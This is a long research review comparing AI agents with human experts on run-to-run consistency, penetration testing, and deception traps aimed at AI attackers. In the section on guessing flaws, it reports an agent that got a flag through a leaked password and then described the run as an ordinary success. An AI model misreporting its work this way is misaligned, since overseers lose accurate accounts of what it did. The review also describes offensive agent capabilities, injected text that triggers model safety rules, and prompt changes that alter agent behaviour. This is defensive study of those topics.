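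The researchers ran each task five times, at temperature zero where that setting was available. Consistency was low for all 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and had improved much less than accuracy over two years. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest this is because larger models have more ways to do a task. Smaller models may also score well partly because a weak model that never solves a task gets a perfect score for consistency.

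Newer models also vary. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 100 difficult programming tasks, five times each, and awarded partial credit. The table shows the three models with the highest average scores. The spread is the standard deviation of a model's scores on the same task, averaged across tasks.

| Model | Average score | Spread within a task | Tasks fully solved at least once | Tasks fully solved all five times |
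|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 13.6 points | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 7.3 points | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 16.9 points | 25 | 1 |

The two leading models, Opus and Astra, had similar averages, but Opus fully solved more tasks at least once, while Astra was more likely to repeat a success. Astra also took a median of 33 steps, against 160 for Opus. This fits the link between long action sequences and inconsistency, although Gemini 3.8 Flash took a median of 166 steps and varied less than Opus.

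The benchmark's makers chose tasks that are difficult for current models, and success is bound to vary more on these than on tasks that are trivial or impossible for a model. Repeated runs agree more often in results from METR, which tests AI agents on tasks of many different lengths. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis in which all of an agent's runs at a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

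If an agent succeeds in half of its attempts at a group of tasks, and each attempt is like a coin toss, five attempts at the same task will all have the same result only about 6% of the time. If the agent instead always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails the others, the five results will always match. Repeated attempts by METR's agents match more often than independent attempts would, so some of what looks like randomness comes from differences between tasks. Someone who has seen an agent fail a task once has good reason to expect it to fail that task again.

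### How consistent are human experts?

Human experts also give different answers when they repeat a task. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, gave 72 examiners pairs of fingerprints that they had compared about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints came from the same person and 90.1% of their decisions that the prints came from different people. When they changed a decision, they usually switched to "inconclusive". They were less consistent on comparisons they considered difficult.

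The examiners' mistakes were much less repeatable than their decisions in general. Examiners who had wrongly ruled out a match repeated the mistake only 30% of the time. If we treat each comparison as a pass-or-fail question, with this mistake as the failure, their error-incoherence is about 0.7, the same as model B's before it improved. None of the four false matches in the retest sample recurred, but four is too few to establish a rate.

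Judgements on a scale can vary even more. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) report in *Noise* that when software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, their estimates differed by 71% on average. When pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their ratings was only 0.61.

These figures show that inconsistency is not a sign that a system reasons unlike a human. They don't show whether people or models are more consistent, because nobody gave both the same cases under the same conditions. The causes are partly different, since a person's judgement can change with tiredness or mood, while a model's can change with the number of other people using the server. Models are also easier to study, because a model without stored memory can attempt the same task 1,000 times in an afternoon, whereas an examiner may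 remember a case, which is one reason to wait months before repeating it.

### Predicting the failure rate

An erratic model can be predictable on average over many runs. We can't predict whether model B will fail its next question, but if it makes 1,000 independent attempts, it will fail about 300 of them, with a 95% chance that the number will be between about 270 and 330. Claude Fable 5.1 varied more within a task than any other model that Vrdoljak and colleagues tested, yet its average over all 100 tasks was the most stable, with a margin of only 0.4 points either way. Its good and bad runs on different tasks largely cancelled out.

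Repetition can also reduce the number of failures. If someone can check B's answers, five attempts will include at least one correct answer 99.8% of the time. If nobody can check them but each question has only two possible answers, taking the majority answer from five attempts cuts B's failure rate from 30% to about 16%. Neither method helps A, which fails the same three questions however often it tries. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, bias stayed the same but variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging ten left about a tenth of it.

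Averaging over repeated runs works for answers but often not for actions, because some actions can't be undone. If an agent deletes a customer's records in one run out of ten, the other nine runs don't restore them. The chance of such a rare event then matters more than the average result, and measuring it takes many runs. An agent that completes 300 independent runs without deleting anything it shouldn't could still have a true accident rate as high as about 1%.

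A measured rate also applies only to similar tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple way to extend it to longer ones. If an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task, then

success rate = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

where t is the time a person would need and h is the agent's half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

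Ord later abandoned the idea of a constant risk of failure, and argued in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk falls as an agent gets further into a task. Zhao replies that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't show this. If some tasks carry a high risk in every minute and others a low one, the long tasks that an agent completes will mostly be low-risk. The risk will then seem to fall with time even if it is constant within each task.

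In four experiments with two openly available reasoning models, Zhao also found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions of the task. The longer version also required longer lists in the prompt, and these seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. A company that measures an agent's failure rate on short tasks may therefore underestimate how often the agent will fail on long ones, even at steps it normally gets right.

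## Do AI agents search for security flaws the way human testers do?

AI agents go through much the same stages as human testers, but they are worse at deciding where to look and often guess the type of flaw as soon as they see how a system behaves. They find many of the flaws that people find, and some that people miss. Most of the detailed comparisons with people used models from 2025, so they probably understate what current agents can do. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that by November 2026 agents had found, confirmed and fixed flaws in real software without human help.

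### How people test a system

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The tester usually starts by finding which machines are reachable, then lists the software each one runs. Next, the tester probes the most likely weak points, exploits a flaw to show it is real, and reports how to reproduce and fix it. For example, a tester might find 200 machines, notice that one runs an outdated program, confirm that the program has a known flaw, and show that the flaw exposes staff records.

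In practice, human testers follow these stages loosely. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) recorded the screens of ten professionals. All ten began with automated scans and then checked the results by hand. Some worked through the stages in order and kept careful notes, while others jumped from one weakness to another. The best testers balanced scanning with manual analysis, and weaker ones trusted their tools too much. An agent that skips stages may therefore still be behaving like a human tester.

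### Guessing the flaw first

*Watching Agents Work*, presented in August 2026 by Koyalwar of the security company ProjectDiscovery, examined how AI agents attacked 54 deliberately vulnerable web applications. The agents received little more than an instruction to hack the website, with no source code or hints, and succeeded if they retrieved a hidden piece of text called a flag. Some ran on Anthropic models up to Claude Opus 4.8, and others on four open-weight models. The strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3, solved 45 of the 54 targets.

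Koyalwar counted successes and also read the records of the runs. In most successful runs, the agent guessed the exact flaw to test for without working through the usual stages. One agent wrote "this screams SSRF", referring to server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf. These guesses were usually right, and Koyalwar concludes that on these targets, guessing took less time and fewer resources than a systematic search.

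The failures also suggest that the agents rarely had trouble finding the flaw. Koyalwar examined 54 failed runs (the number of targets is also 54, by coincidence). In 46, the agent attacked the right flaw but could not complete the attack, and only one run failed because the agent never found the flaw. One agent worked out the whole attack but formatted a single character wrongly. Another read a machine's correct address but sent 24 requests in a row to a different address. This resembles potemkin understanding, in which a model can define a concept but not use it.

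These agents may have lacked the ability to finish the attack, or they may have had it and failed on that run. Koyalwar tried two ways to distinguish these explanations, and the results differed by a factor of about five. Repeating the failed runs would help, because an agent that sometimes completes the attack has the ability.

Half of the successes departed from the route the test's makers had intended, which the scores don't show. In a smaller set of runs that Koyalwar checked for side routes, about a quarter of agents got the flag through one, such as a password someone had left exposed. One agent already had a working attack when it found such a password and used that instead. Its final report described an ordinary success and didn't mention the password.

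### A leap, recognition or recall?

An agent that names the flaw almost at once seems to have skipped the steps that would normally lead to the conclusion. Psychologists would not call this insight, because the agent has not reached an impasse or changed its understanding of the problem. It may have recognised a familiar kind of flaw in an unfamiliar application, or recalled this application and its solution from its training data.

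Koyalwar argues that the agents were not recalling solutions, because the test software creates a new flag each time. The agents therefore could not have memorised the flag, but they could have memorised the weakness that leads to it. Pensar, the company that built the test applications, made them open source, so training data collected after their release could have included the code or someone's account of how to break in. Better evidence against recall is that some agents succeeded by exploiting a flaw that Pensar had not planted and that a published solution would not have described.

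Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, a joint project with the security company Wiz, describes a clear example of recognition. An agent saw an ordinary "page not found" message and identified the website's software from the message's structure and time format. It immediately checked for a common mistake in setting up that software and had the flag after six steps.

Human experts also rely on recognition, although Irregular calls this kind of pattern recognition "not human-like". Willison (2026) quotes Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher, who calls vulnerability research "pattern-driven" and thinks it may suit language models better than any other problem in software engineering. This fits the classic finding that experts start by identifying the kind of problem.

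The difference may be that a human tester knows some types of software well, whereas a model has read about nearly all the common ones. Researchers would need to record both groups' first guesses on the same targets to find out whether agents guess more often or more accurately than experts. Koyalwar only estimates how long people would take, and Irregular had a single human tester.

Recognition also produces false alarms. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a June comparison of agents with a rule-based scanner, found that models did best on familiar flaws with obvious signs. In one project, they found the same four flaws in all 25 runs. But they could also mistake harmless code that looked vulnerable for code that an attacker could exploit. A person who relies on recognition can make the same mistake, so the best professionals check by hand.

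### Ten professionals and a university network

The most realistic comparison of agents with people is a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues, which used that year's models. Ten professionals and several agents looked for flaws in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid each professional $2,000, asked for at least ten hours of work, and compared the results with those from the agents' first ten hours.

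The researchers also built an agent system called ARTEMIS. A supervisor model divides the work among other agents, and a separate component tries to reproduce each flaw before ARTEMIS reports it. One version used GPT-5 throughout. The other used several models as supervisors, including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 for the remaining agents.

Each valid flaw earned

points = D + E + S

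where D is how hard the flaw was to detect, E is how hard it was to exploit, and S is its severity, from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw. A tester who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost a fifth of E instead of gaining E. For example, a critical flaw with D and E both equal to 3 was worth 14 points if the tester exploited it and 10.4 otherwise. The table shows some of the results.

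| Tester | Rank out of 15 | Points | Flaws reported | Valid reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 111.4 | 13 | 13 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 2 | 95.2 | 11 | 9 |
| Second-best professional | 3 | 90.0 | 8 | 8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 53.2 | 11 | 6 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 38.6 | 7 | 4 |
| Lowest-ranked professional | 13 | 25.4 | 3 | 3 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 23.6 | 7 | 4 |
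| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 19.4 | 5 | 4 |

ARTEMIS's second place depends partly on the scoring. Two professionals each reported 13 valid flaws, so it would have come third on a simple count. The best professional also had the advantage of having studied the public part of the network before the test began. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants for a meaningful statistical test.

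The agents raised more false alarms. The reviewers rejected seven of the 22 reports from the two versions of ARTEMIS and two of the professionals' 71, and one of those two was a duplicate. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a login to a machine because the server had successfully returned a page. A person looking at the screen would have seen immediately that the page was the login form, which the server had sent back after rejecting the password.

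The paper's summary compares ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with a professional at $60. But the $18 version came seventh, and the version that came second cost $59 an hour. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the wages of the researcher who watched the agents at all times or of the university employee who monitored the network.

GPT-5 also performed very differently in different software. It outscored five of the ten professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, two in OpenAI's Codex, and none in CyAgent. Knowing which model an agent uses is therefore not enough to predict how well it will test a network. Three other agents found nothing, because two refused the task and one stalled during the survey.

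ARTEMIS and the professionals worked through a similar cycle of scanning, choosing a target, probing and exploiting. But when a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS could immediately assign another agent to it, and at one point it had eight working in parallel. The second-best professional noticed a promising server and meant to come back to it but never did. The best professionals, though, tended to use one flaw to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS usually reported the flaw and moved on.

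Some differences came from the tools each side used. Most of the professionals found a web page that let them take control of Windows computers. ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical pages, so it looked up known problems with the product and reported some minor ones. The professionals gave up on an old server when their modern browsers rejected its outdated encryption, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line. Better tools could remove these differences without changing how the agent or the person reasons.

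### Knowing where to look

Lin and colleagues also tested why ARTEMIS had missed some of the flaws that people found. They had the GPT-5 version look for four of these flaws with five levels of help, from a detailed hint to just the name of the machine. It found each flaw at least once, which suggests that it could carry out the attacks but hadn't identified where to use them. However, they ran the test only once at each level, and more help did not always lead to success.

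This seems to contradict Koyalwar, whose agents usually found the flaw but couldn't finish the attack. The two studies used different models, but they also used different targets. Koyalwar's agents were each told to hack one small application, so they could reasonably assume that it had a flaw. ARTEMIS had to choose where to look among thousands of machines, most of which had nothing worth finding, and that is a different skill from recognising a flaw on a given page.

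Wiz and Irregular compared both situations using the same flaws. They built ten challenges based on real incidents, and an experienced human tester solved all ten in advance. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025, solved nine when given one website at a time. Each success cost less than $10, including failed attempts. On three challenges, only 30% to 60% of runs succeeded. Even at 30%, five independent runs would include at least one success 83% of the time.

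When the researchers instead directed the agents to the domain hosting all the challenges, the agents found fewer of the flaws, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The agents jumped between websites and tested for superficial problems, while the human tester concentrated on whatever looked promising.

The challenge that no agent solved required finding a password in the history of a public code repository, but the agents kept attacking the website itself. In another challenge, the flaw was a folder that anyone could open. A human tester would normally find this early with a standard tool that tries thousands of common folder names. The agents wrote their own lists of names, and when a list lacked the right one, they moved on to much more sophisticated attacks and failed.

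Wiz and Irregular saw something similar when they investigated a real break-in. They gave an agent a few web addresses from an initial search, and it spent about an hour and 500 actions trying complicated attacks on them without success. A human investigator then searched much more widely and found the exposed page in about five minutes. Irregular's summary is that AI keeps trying variations of the same approach, while humans switch to a different one.

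The break-in is weak evidence for such a general rule. The investigator had watched the agent fail, and so already knew that those addresses were probably the wrong place to look. The agent had also started with misleading partial results. Still, Qwen models kept wrong answers to rebus puzzles more often when they could see their earlier reasoning, so a fresh start might help an agent too.

A plan can make agents more consistent. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) compared a single GPT-5 agent on 30 web challenges with a version that had separate components for planning and for checking each action. In failed runs, the single agent often moved from one plausible but irrelevant idea to another. With a plan, the number of challenges solved in all three attempts rose from 12 to 16. But each version solved 19 challenges at least once, as did Anthropic's Claude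 Code, using Claude Opus 4.5.

So the plan helped agents repeat their successes but did not increase the number of challenges they could solve. This partly supports Koyalwar's view that working more methodically would not have made the failed runs succeed. ARTEMIS also made little difference on small challenges, where GPT-5 solved 48.6% with it and 45.9% with simpler software. Its task lists and notes seem to have helped more on the university network, where an agent had to keep track of many machines for hours.

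### Flaws that don't cause a crash

Bouchari and colleagues found that failures clustered in a few kinds of challenge. One was business logic, where the software does what its code tells it to but the rules are wrong. Suppose an online shop lets a customer claim the same refund twice. Nothing crashes and no error appears, so a tester has to understand what the shop is supposed to do to notice the flaw.

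Conventional tools have difficulty finding such flaws, which are called logic bugs. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs and reports that the simplest methods worked best. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that the tests found flaws in macOS, the compiler for the programming language Rust, a part of Linux called eBPF, and Caliptra, a design for security hardware.

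These flaws were previously undisclosed, so the models could not have remembered published accounts of them, but they could have recognised similarities to older flaws. Simple methods succeeded, which suggests that a capable model doesn't need people to give it an elaborate search procedure. But this is weak evidence about whether the model reasons like a person, because a simple instruction can start a long and complicated search.

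Anthropic made a more direct claim of resemblance in February 2026, when it said that Claude Opus 4.6 reads code "the way a human researcher would". As examples, it said the model looked at past fixes to find similar mistakes that nobody had corrected, noticed patterns that tend to cause trouble, and worked out which input would break a piece of code. Human researchers do these things, and doing them distinguishes the model from a fuzzer, which is the comparison Anthropic was making.

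But some of the flaws Opus 4.6 found had gone unnoticed for decades. If it searched as people do, it must have searched more thoroughly, noticed connections they had missed, or looked at code nobody had examined closely. Thoroughness alone could explain much of the difference, because a person checking whether an old mistake recurs elsewhere in a large program may stop after twenty files, while a model can continue through thousands.

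WorkOS's *A prompt that finds deep logic bugs* (2026) supports this explanation. The company, which makes login software, said in July that a carefully refined prompt had found serious logic bugs in its own code that manual reviews and automated tools had missed. An experienced researcher would normally have spent days following data through the system to find them. The time this takes seems to have been as much of an obstacle for people as the reasoning.

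The results of Bouchari and colleagues differ partly because they used models from 2025. The task may also have made a difference, since their agents could only interact with a running website, whereas WorkOS ran the prompt on the code itself, which contains much more information about what the software is meant to do.

### Do people and AI find the same flaws?

People and AI tools find many of the same flaws, but each finds some that the other misses. The ARTEMIS version that came second found several of the flaws that professionals reported, such as unchanged factory passwords. But four of its nine valid findings have no obvious counterpart in the professionals' lists. These involved a smart lighting controller, a room monitoring system, the servers that translate names into network addresses, and file servers hosting malware.

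Those four are weak evidence that AI finds distinctive flaws, because the professionals also found different flaws from one another. Most of them found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. On a network of 8,000 machines, any new tester is likely to find something that the others missed. To show that AI finds distinctive flaws, researchers would have to show that an agent's list differs from people's lists more than people's lists differ from one another.

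The same problem affects a larger experiment from November 2026. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compared 20 human testers who could use a language model with 20 similar testers who could not. The two groups had 46 findings in common. The assisted group made another 58 and the unassisted group another 16, so the assisted group also made about three-quarters of the unassisted group's findings.

The 16 findings that only unassisted people made included ten of high severity and one critical flaw. The model may have drawn the assisted testers' attention away from these flaws, or two groups of unassisted people might have differed just as much. Assisted testers averaged 66 points and unassisted testers 27, but the highest individual score belonged to someone working without a model. The experiment tested people with AI help, so it can't show what an agent would find by itself.

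AI assistance began to make such a difference only fairly recently. In an earlier RAND study, people attempting offensive security tasks gained no statistically significant benefit from AI. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI available in April 2026 made such tasks feasible for many more people than the models of 2025 had, including people without special expertise.

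The number of flaws that newer models find is hard to explain by ordinary differences between testers. *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that in April 2026 alone, Claude Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. The model found them faster than Microsoft's engineers could fix them. If human testers had known about these bugs, Microsoft would presumably have fixed many of them already.

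However, a long list of new bugs doesn't show that people tend to overlook bugs of that kind. An agent that searched exactly as a person does, but for far longer, would also find many unreported flaws. The list also doesn't show how many flaws the agent missed. A company that replaced its human testers with an agent might fix hundreds more bugs but miss one that a person would have noticed.

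## Can defenders predict AI attackers from what they know about human ones?

Some of what defenders know about human attackers also applies to AI ones, but it doesn't reliably predict how AI attackers respond to traps. Testing a model repeatedly gives better forecasts, though mainly of broad features, such as which service it will attack first, and does little to predict the exact route it will take.

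### Traps that exploit human biases

Defenders have long used honeypots, fake systems that look worth attacking. Legitimate users have no reason to touch one, so anyone who does is probably an intruder. In 2023, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced ReSCIND, a programme to build defences around the psychology of attackers. FCW's *IARPA's plan to hack the brains of hackers* (2023) says it will run for 45 months in three phases. The programme's manager, Kimberly Ferguson-Walter, says in Federal News Network's *IARPA opens research into ‘cognitive vulnerabilities’ of cyber hackers* that honeypots are a good idea, but that the psychology behind them feels like "more of an afterthought".

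IARPA wanted these defences to make attackers waste time and effort. For example, an attacker may keep working on a locked file because they have already spent hours on it, a bias called the sunk cost fallacy. According to CDO Magazine, five companies won contracts, including Raytheon, SRI International and GrammaTech.

*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the main experiments with people, which Raytheon and its partners ran. Sixty-one people with hacking skills each had two days to break into a simulated small business and steal its data. The network had 38 machines, 13 of them on the route to the most valuable data. It contained traps for 41 of the participants but not for the other 20.

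One trap was a note, apparently from an earlier attacker, with login details that might work. Participants could try them immediately or prepare a slower but more reliable attack. The researchers expected loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, to make participants favour the login details, because the slower attack would feel like lost time. Another trap was a set of accounts that seemed to have administrator powers but didn't.

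In the last two rounds of the experiment, the 22 people who faced traps aimed 49.5% of their commands at machines on the route, compared with 67.8% for the 20 people who faced none. Those who faced traps also tended to make less progress and set off more alarms. The groups took part a few months apart, so something besides the traps may have contributed to these differences.

A bigger problem is that the results don't show that bias was responsible. A perfectly rational attacker might also try login details from a note, since it takes only seconds. Beltz and colleagues found no significant effect of the fake administrator accounts on how often people used such accounts or how soon they tried to gain more powers. The cause matters for predicting AI attackers because a trap that relies on a human bias will work on a model only if the model shares that bias, while a trap that works because taking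 the bait is reasonable should work on any competent attacker.

*A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense* (Hitaj, Denker and colleagues, 2025) describes an SRI experiment in which hackers at two conferences tried two similar challenges, one with a trap and one without. Half the hackers got the trap in one challenge and half in the other. Because each hacker worked both with and without a trap, differences between groups mattered less. In one version of the trap, half the entries in a log mentioned a harmless page, and only a tenth mentioned the page with the real flaw. The traps worked in only one of the two challenges, where hackers spent 31 seconds on harmless pages when the trap was present and 10 seconds when it was absent.

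Measuring an attacker's biases is harder still. Hans, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis*, counted how many techniques 17 testers used to keep their access to a network, on the theory that people who fear losses will use more. Testers who described themselves as risk-takers tended to use fewer (correlation −0.43), but with so few people this could be due to chance (p = 0.065). Defenders therefore have little firm knowledge about the psychology of human attackers to apply to AI.

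### Base rate neglect

Base rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something is overall (its base rate) when judging a particular case. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 servers hold valuable data. The word "finance" appears in the names of 9 of those 10, and also in the names of 99 of the other 990. Of the 108 servers with "finance" in their names, 9 are valuable, so the chance that any one of them is valuable is about 8%. An attacker who neglects the base rate may think such a server is almost certainly valuable, because nine in ten valuable servers have "finance" in their names.

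*Comparing the Cognitive Vulnerabilities of Human Pen-Testers to an LLM* (Inoue and Fry, 2026) reports that an AI agent appeared much more prone to this mistake than human testers were. The study, done for GrammaTech, gave people and the agent the same simulated attack and looked for 13 psychological effects, including anchoring, framing and the sunk cost fallacy. If the result holds more widely, misleading names might fool an agent more often than a person. But the mistake may waste less of the agent's time, because it might get through 108 servers in an hour, while a person might spend days investigating them.

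Some of the traps failed on the agent for reasons unrelated to bias. GrammaTech's *Comparing the Cognitive Vulnerabilities of Human and AI Based Penetration Testers* describes web pages with sections that stayed hidden until someone opened them. The researchers could tell what interested a person from the sections they opened. The agent read each page's entire source code as soon as it loaded, including the hidden sections, so it never had to open anything.

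Another trap was a harshly worded warning that popped up when an attacker took a particular action. It relied on the hot stove effect, in which one bad experience puts people off trying something again. The agent had read the warning in the source code before it did anything to trigger it. Inoue and Fry add that the agent had no concept of time and worked much faster than people.

The agent may still be susceptible to the hot stove effect, because the pop-up failed to give it the bad experience that was supposed to deter it. An agent that looks at screenshots instead of source code might see the pop-up at the intended moment. To predict whether such a trap will work, a defender needs to know both how the agent's software presents a web page to the model and how the model reasons.

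The published abstract leaves out most of what a defender would need to use these findings. It omits the model's name, the number of human participants, the number of agent runs, the size of the differences, and whether people or the agent had more success at hacking. It reports who was more susceptible for only one of the 13 effects, base rate neglect. GrammaTech's web page has a heading for a poster with nothing under it, and the company does not appear to have published a full paper.

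The abstract also doesn't explain how the researchers measured each effect, and researchers can use the same name for different behaviour. In the Raytheon experiment, software raised an attacker's score for base rate neglect whenever the attacker repeated a method that had just worked or dropped one that had just failed, though a sensible attacker would often do both. Inoue and Fry's example of the gambler's fallacy is an attacker who expects another success after several in a row. Psychologists usually call that the hot hand fallacy and use "gambler's fallacy" for the opposite expectation. A defender who read only the abstract could not tell which way the agent was likely to err.

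### Obvious bait

*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, reports a larger comparison by Prinos, Brush and Denton. They showed 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as lists of files, to 21 models and asked which lines looked worth attacking and which looked like traps. The models chose to attack traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human professionals who had taken the test in an earlier study.

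Capable models in this test readily took bait as obvious as a file called passwords.txt, which people who know human attackers might expect to fool only less capable ones. The models' remarks about traps did not help predict which models would attack. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98% of its reasoning and attacked 73% of the traps, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned them in 10% and attacked 68%.

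When decoys were present, people attacked real weaknesses 22% less often, but the models' rate did not change significantly. Defenders therefore could not rely on decoys to draw AI attackers away from valuable systems, though the decoys might still reveal an attack.

According to the white paper, models that identified a trap while reasoning attacked it anyway 73% of the time. That figure may include some ordinary failures to spot a trap. In one of the paper's own examples, Kimi K2.5 called two lines bait and then attacked a third, which it had not recognised as a trap.

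hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, notes that each model answered a single fixed prompt, with no tools or memory. Choosing a trap therefore had no consequences, and a model had little reason to be careful. The results also conflict with a test by Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, which let ten leading models attack a live cloud system. hrbrmstr reports that simply telling the models there might be decoys sharply reduced their success. In this respect the models resembled people, because Hitaj and colleagues cite evidence that such a warning can also slow professional testers.

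An attacker's instructions can also make a trap much less effective. *Rouxii* (2026) reports that changing only the prompt raised the share of honeypots that AI attackers recognised from 19% to 97%.

Where defenders put bait may matter more than how it exploits an attacker's biases. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes two sessions in which a small model found a real key that a web page had leaked, used it to steal records, and never looked at the decoys nearby. When Ghifiardi replaced the leaked key with a fake one, another small model used the fake in 19 of 20 sessions. We could have predicted both results from the models' goal, without knowing their biases, because each used the key that seemed to lead to the records.

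Removing the leak without adding a fake key prevented theft just as well, in all 20 sessions, but didn't reveal the attacker. The models were small, and in those 20 sessions their instructions told them where to look. In another test, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key used the fake one instead, and the system cut it off.

Defenders can also exploit weaknesses that people don't have, which studying human attackers would not reveal. Tracebit plants short pieces of text in fake secrets to set off an AI model's safety rules, so that the model stops the attack. SecurityBrief UK reports that in 152 runs with five models, this cut the share of attacks that gained administrator access from 57% to 5%. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, describes defences that exploit models' limited memory and the way they split text into tokens.

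### Four hundred attacks on one target

Researchers can test how predictable a model is by running the same attack many times. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each against the same vulnerable server. The server hosted an online shop with a database flaw, a remote login service with a weak password, and a file server that anyone could open and that held a file of login details.

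| Model | Usual first target | Average step of first success | Distinct strategies in 100 runs | Broke into all three services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Shop (67% of runs) | 4.0 | 28 | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Shop (90%) | 4.0 | 48 | 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini | File server (82%) | 6.0 | 98 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | File server (63%) | 5.6 | 69 | 25% |

Defenders could usually have predicted GPT-4o-mini's first target, since it started with the file server 82% of the time, but they could almost never have predicted its full strategy from an earlier run.

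GPT-4o-mini may have been less erratic than its number of strategies suggests. Erdem defines a strategy as the sequence of labels, such as "reconnaissance" or "web attack", that a model gives its steps, so two runs that differ only by one extra scan count as different strategies. GPT-4o-mini averaged 24 steps per run. If 14 of those steps always had the same label and the other ten each had one of two equally likely labels, a hundred runs would still produce about 95 distinct strategies. But the labels also hide some variation, because two runs with the same labels may use different commands.

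Some of the consistency in the results came from the instructions, which told the models to attack the shop, then the login service, then the file server. Claude and Gemini started with the shop, as instructed. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen usually ignored that order, so their choices are better evidence of the models' own tendencies. Erdem doesn't try to explain why they ignored it. It may be because scanning tools usually list services by port number, and the file server had the lowest.

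The set-up also partly determined when a model first succeeded. The instructions named suitable tools, and the software prompted a model to move on if it repeated itself or stayed too long at one stage of the attack. The definition of success differed between services. A model succeeded against the shop when a tool reported the flaw, but models that began with the file server usually had to read the file of login details, which took more steps. Erdem estimates that defenders would have about 30 seconds between the first scan and the first attack, but warns that this estimate may not apply elsewhere.

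Claude's results are especially hard to compare with the others. Erdem meant to run every model at a temperature of 0.3, but Claude ran at 1.0, which should have made its runs more varied. Overloaded servers at Anthropic also cut short 39 of those runs, many of which looked almost identical because they ended after about three steps. The other three models ran at the same temperature as each other and still ranged from 48 to 98 strategies.

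An early choice sometimes made later behaviour easier to predict. Qwen tried login details from the file server on the login service in 57% of runs, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 49%. Claude and Gemini never did, at least partly because they attacked the login service before opening the file server. Qwen also had access to its full history, while the other models had access to only the most recent steps.

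The models also failed in characteristic ways. Qwen declared the job finished too early in 52 runs, while GPT-4o-mini ran out of steps in 23 runs before it had broken into everything. A defender might, for example, expect an attack by Qwen to end after one or two services. But these are older models attacking one simple target, so the particular patterns may not hold for current models.

### Recognising a model by its habits

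Defenders usually don't know which model is attacking them, so they can't easily use what they have learned from tests. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with fake services that make an attacker write something before it can get what it wants. For example, a service might require a written record of a change before it releases login details. The researchers then compared the wording with samples from known models.

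Researchers identified which of 15 models was attacking about 90% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. That figure overstates how distinctive the models' habits are, because the services also prompted agents to name their model, and many answered truthfully. But when the researchers told agents to give a false name, the agents' writing still helped identify the model.

Pasquini and colleagues also describe earlier work that identified a model's family from its commands alone in 98% of sessions. That study covered only seven models in one scenario, but it suggests that models have stable habits even when their routes vary.

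A defender who recognises which model is attacking knows which test results to consult, though recognition alone doesn't predict the model's next move. If the commands look like GPT-4o-mini's, for example, Erdem's results suggest watching the file server first.

### Forecasts from people and forecasts from tests

None of these experiments directly compared knowledge of people with repeated testing as ways to predict AI attackers, but their results favour testing. Knowledge of people is most useful where the task leaves any attacker little choice. For example, both people and AI agents have to find out which services a server runs before they can attack them, and both have good reason to try a key they find.

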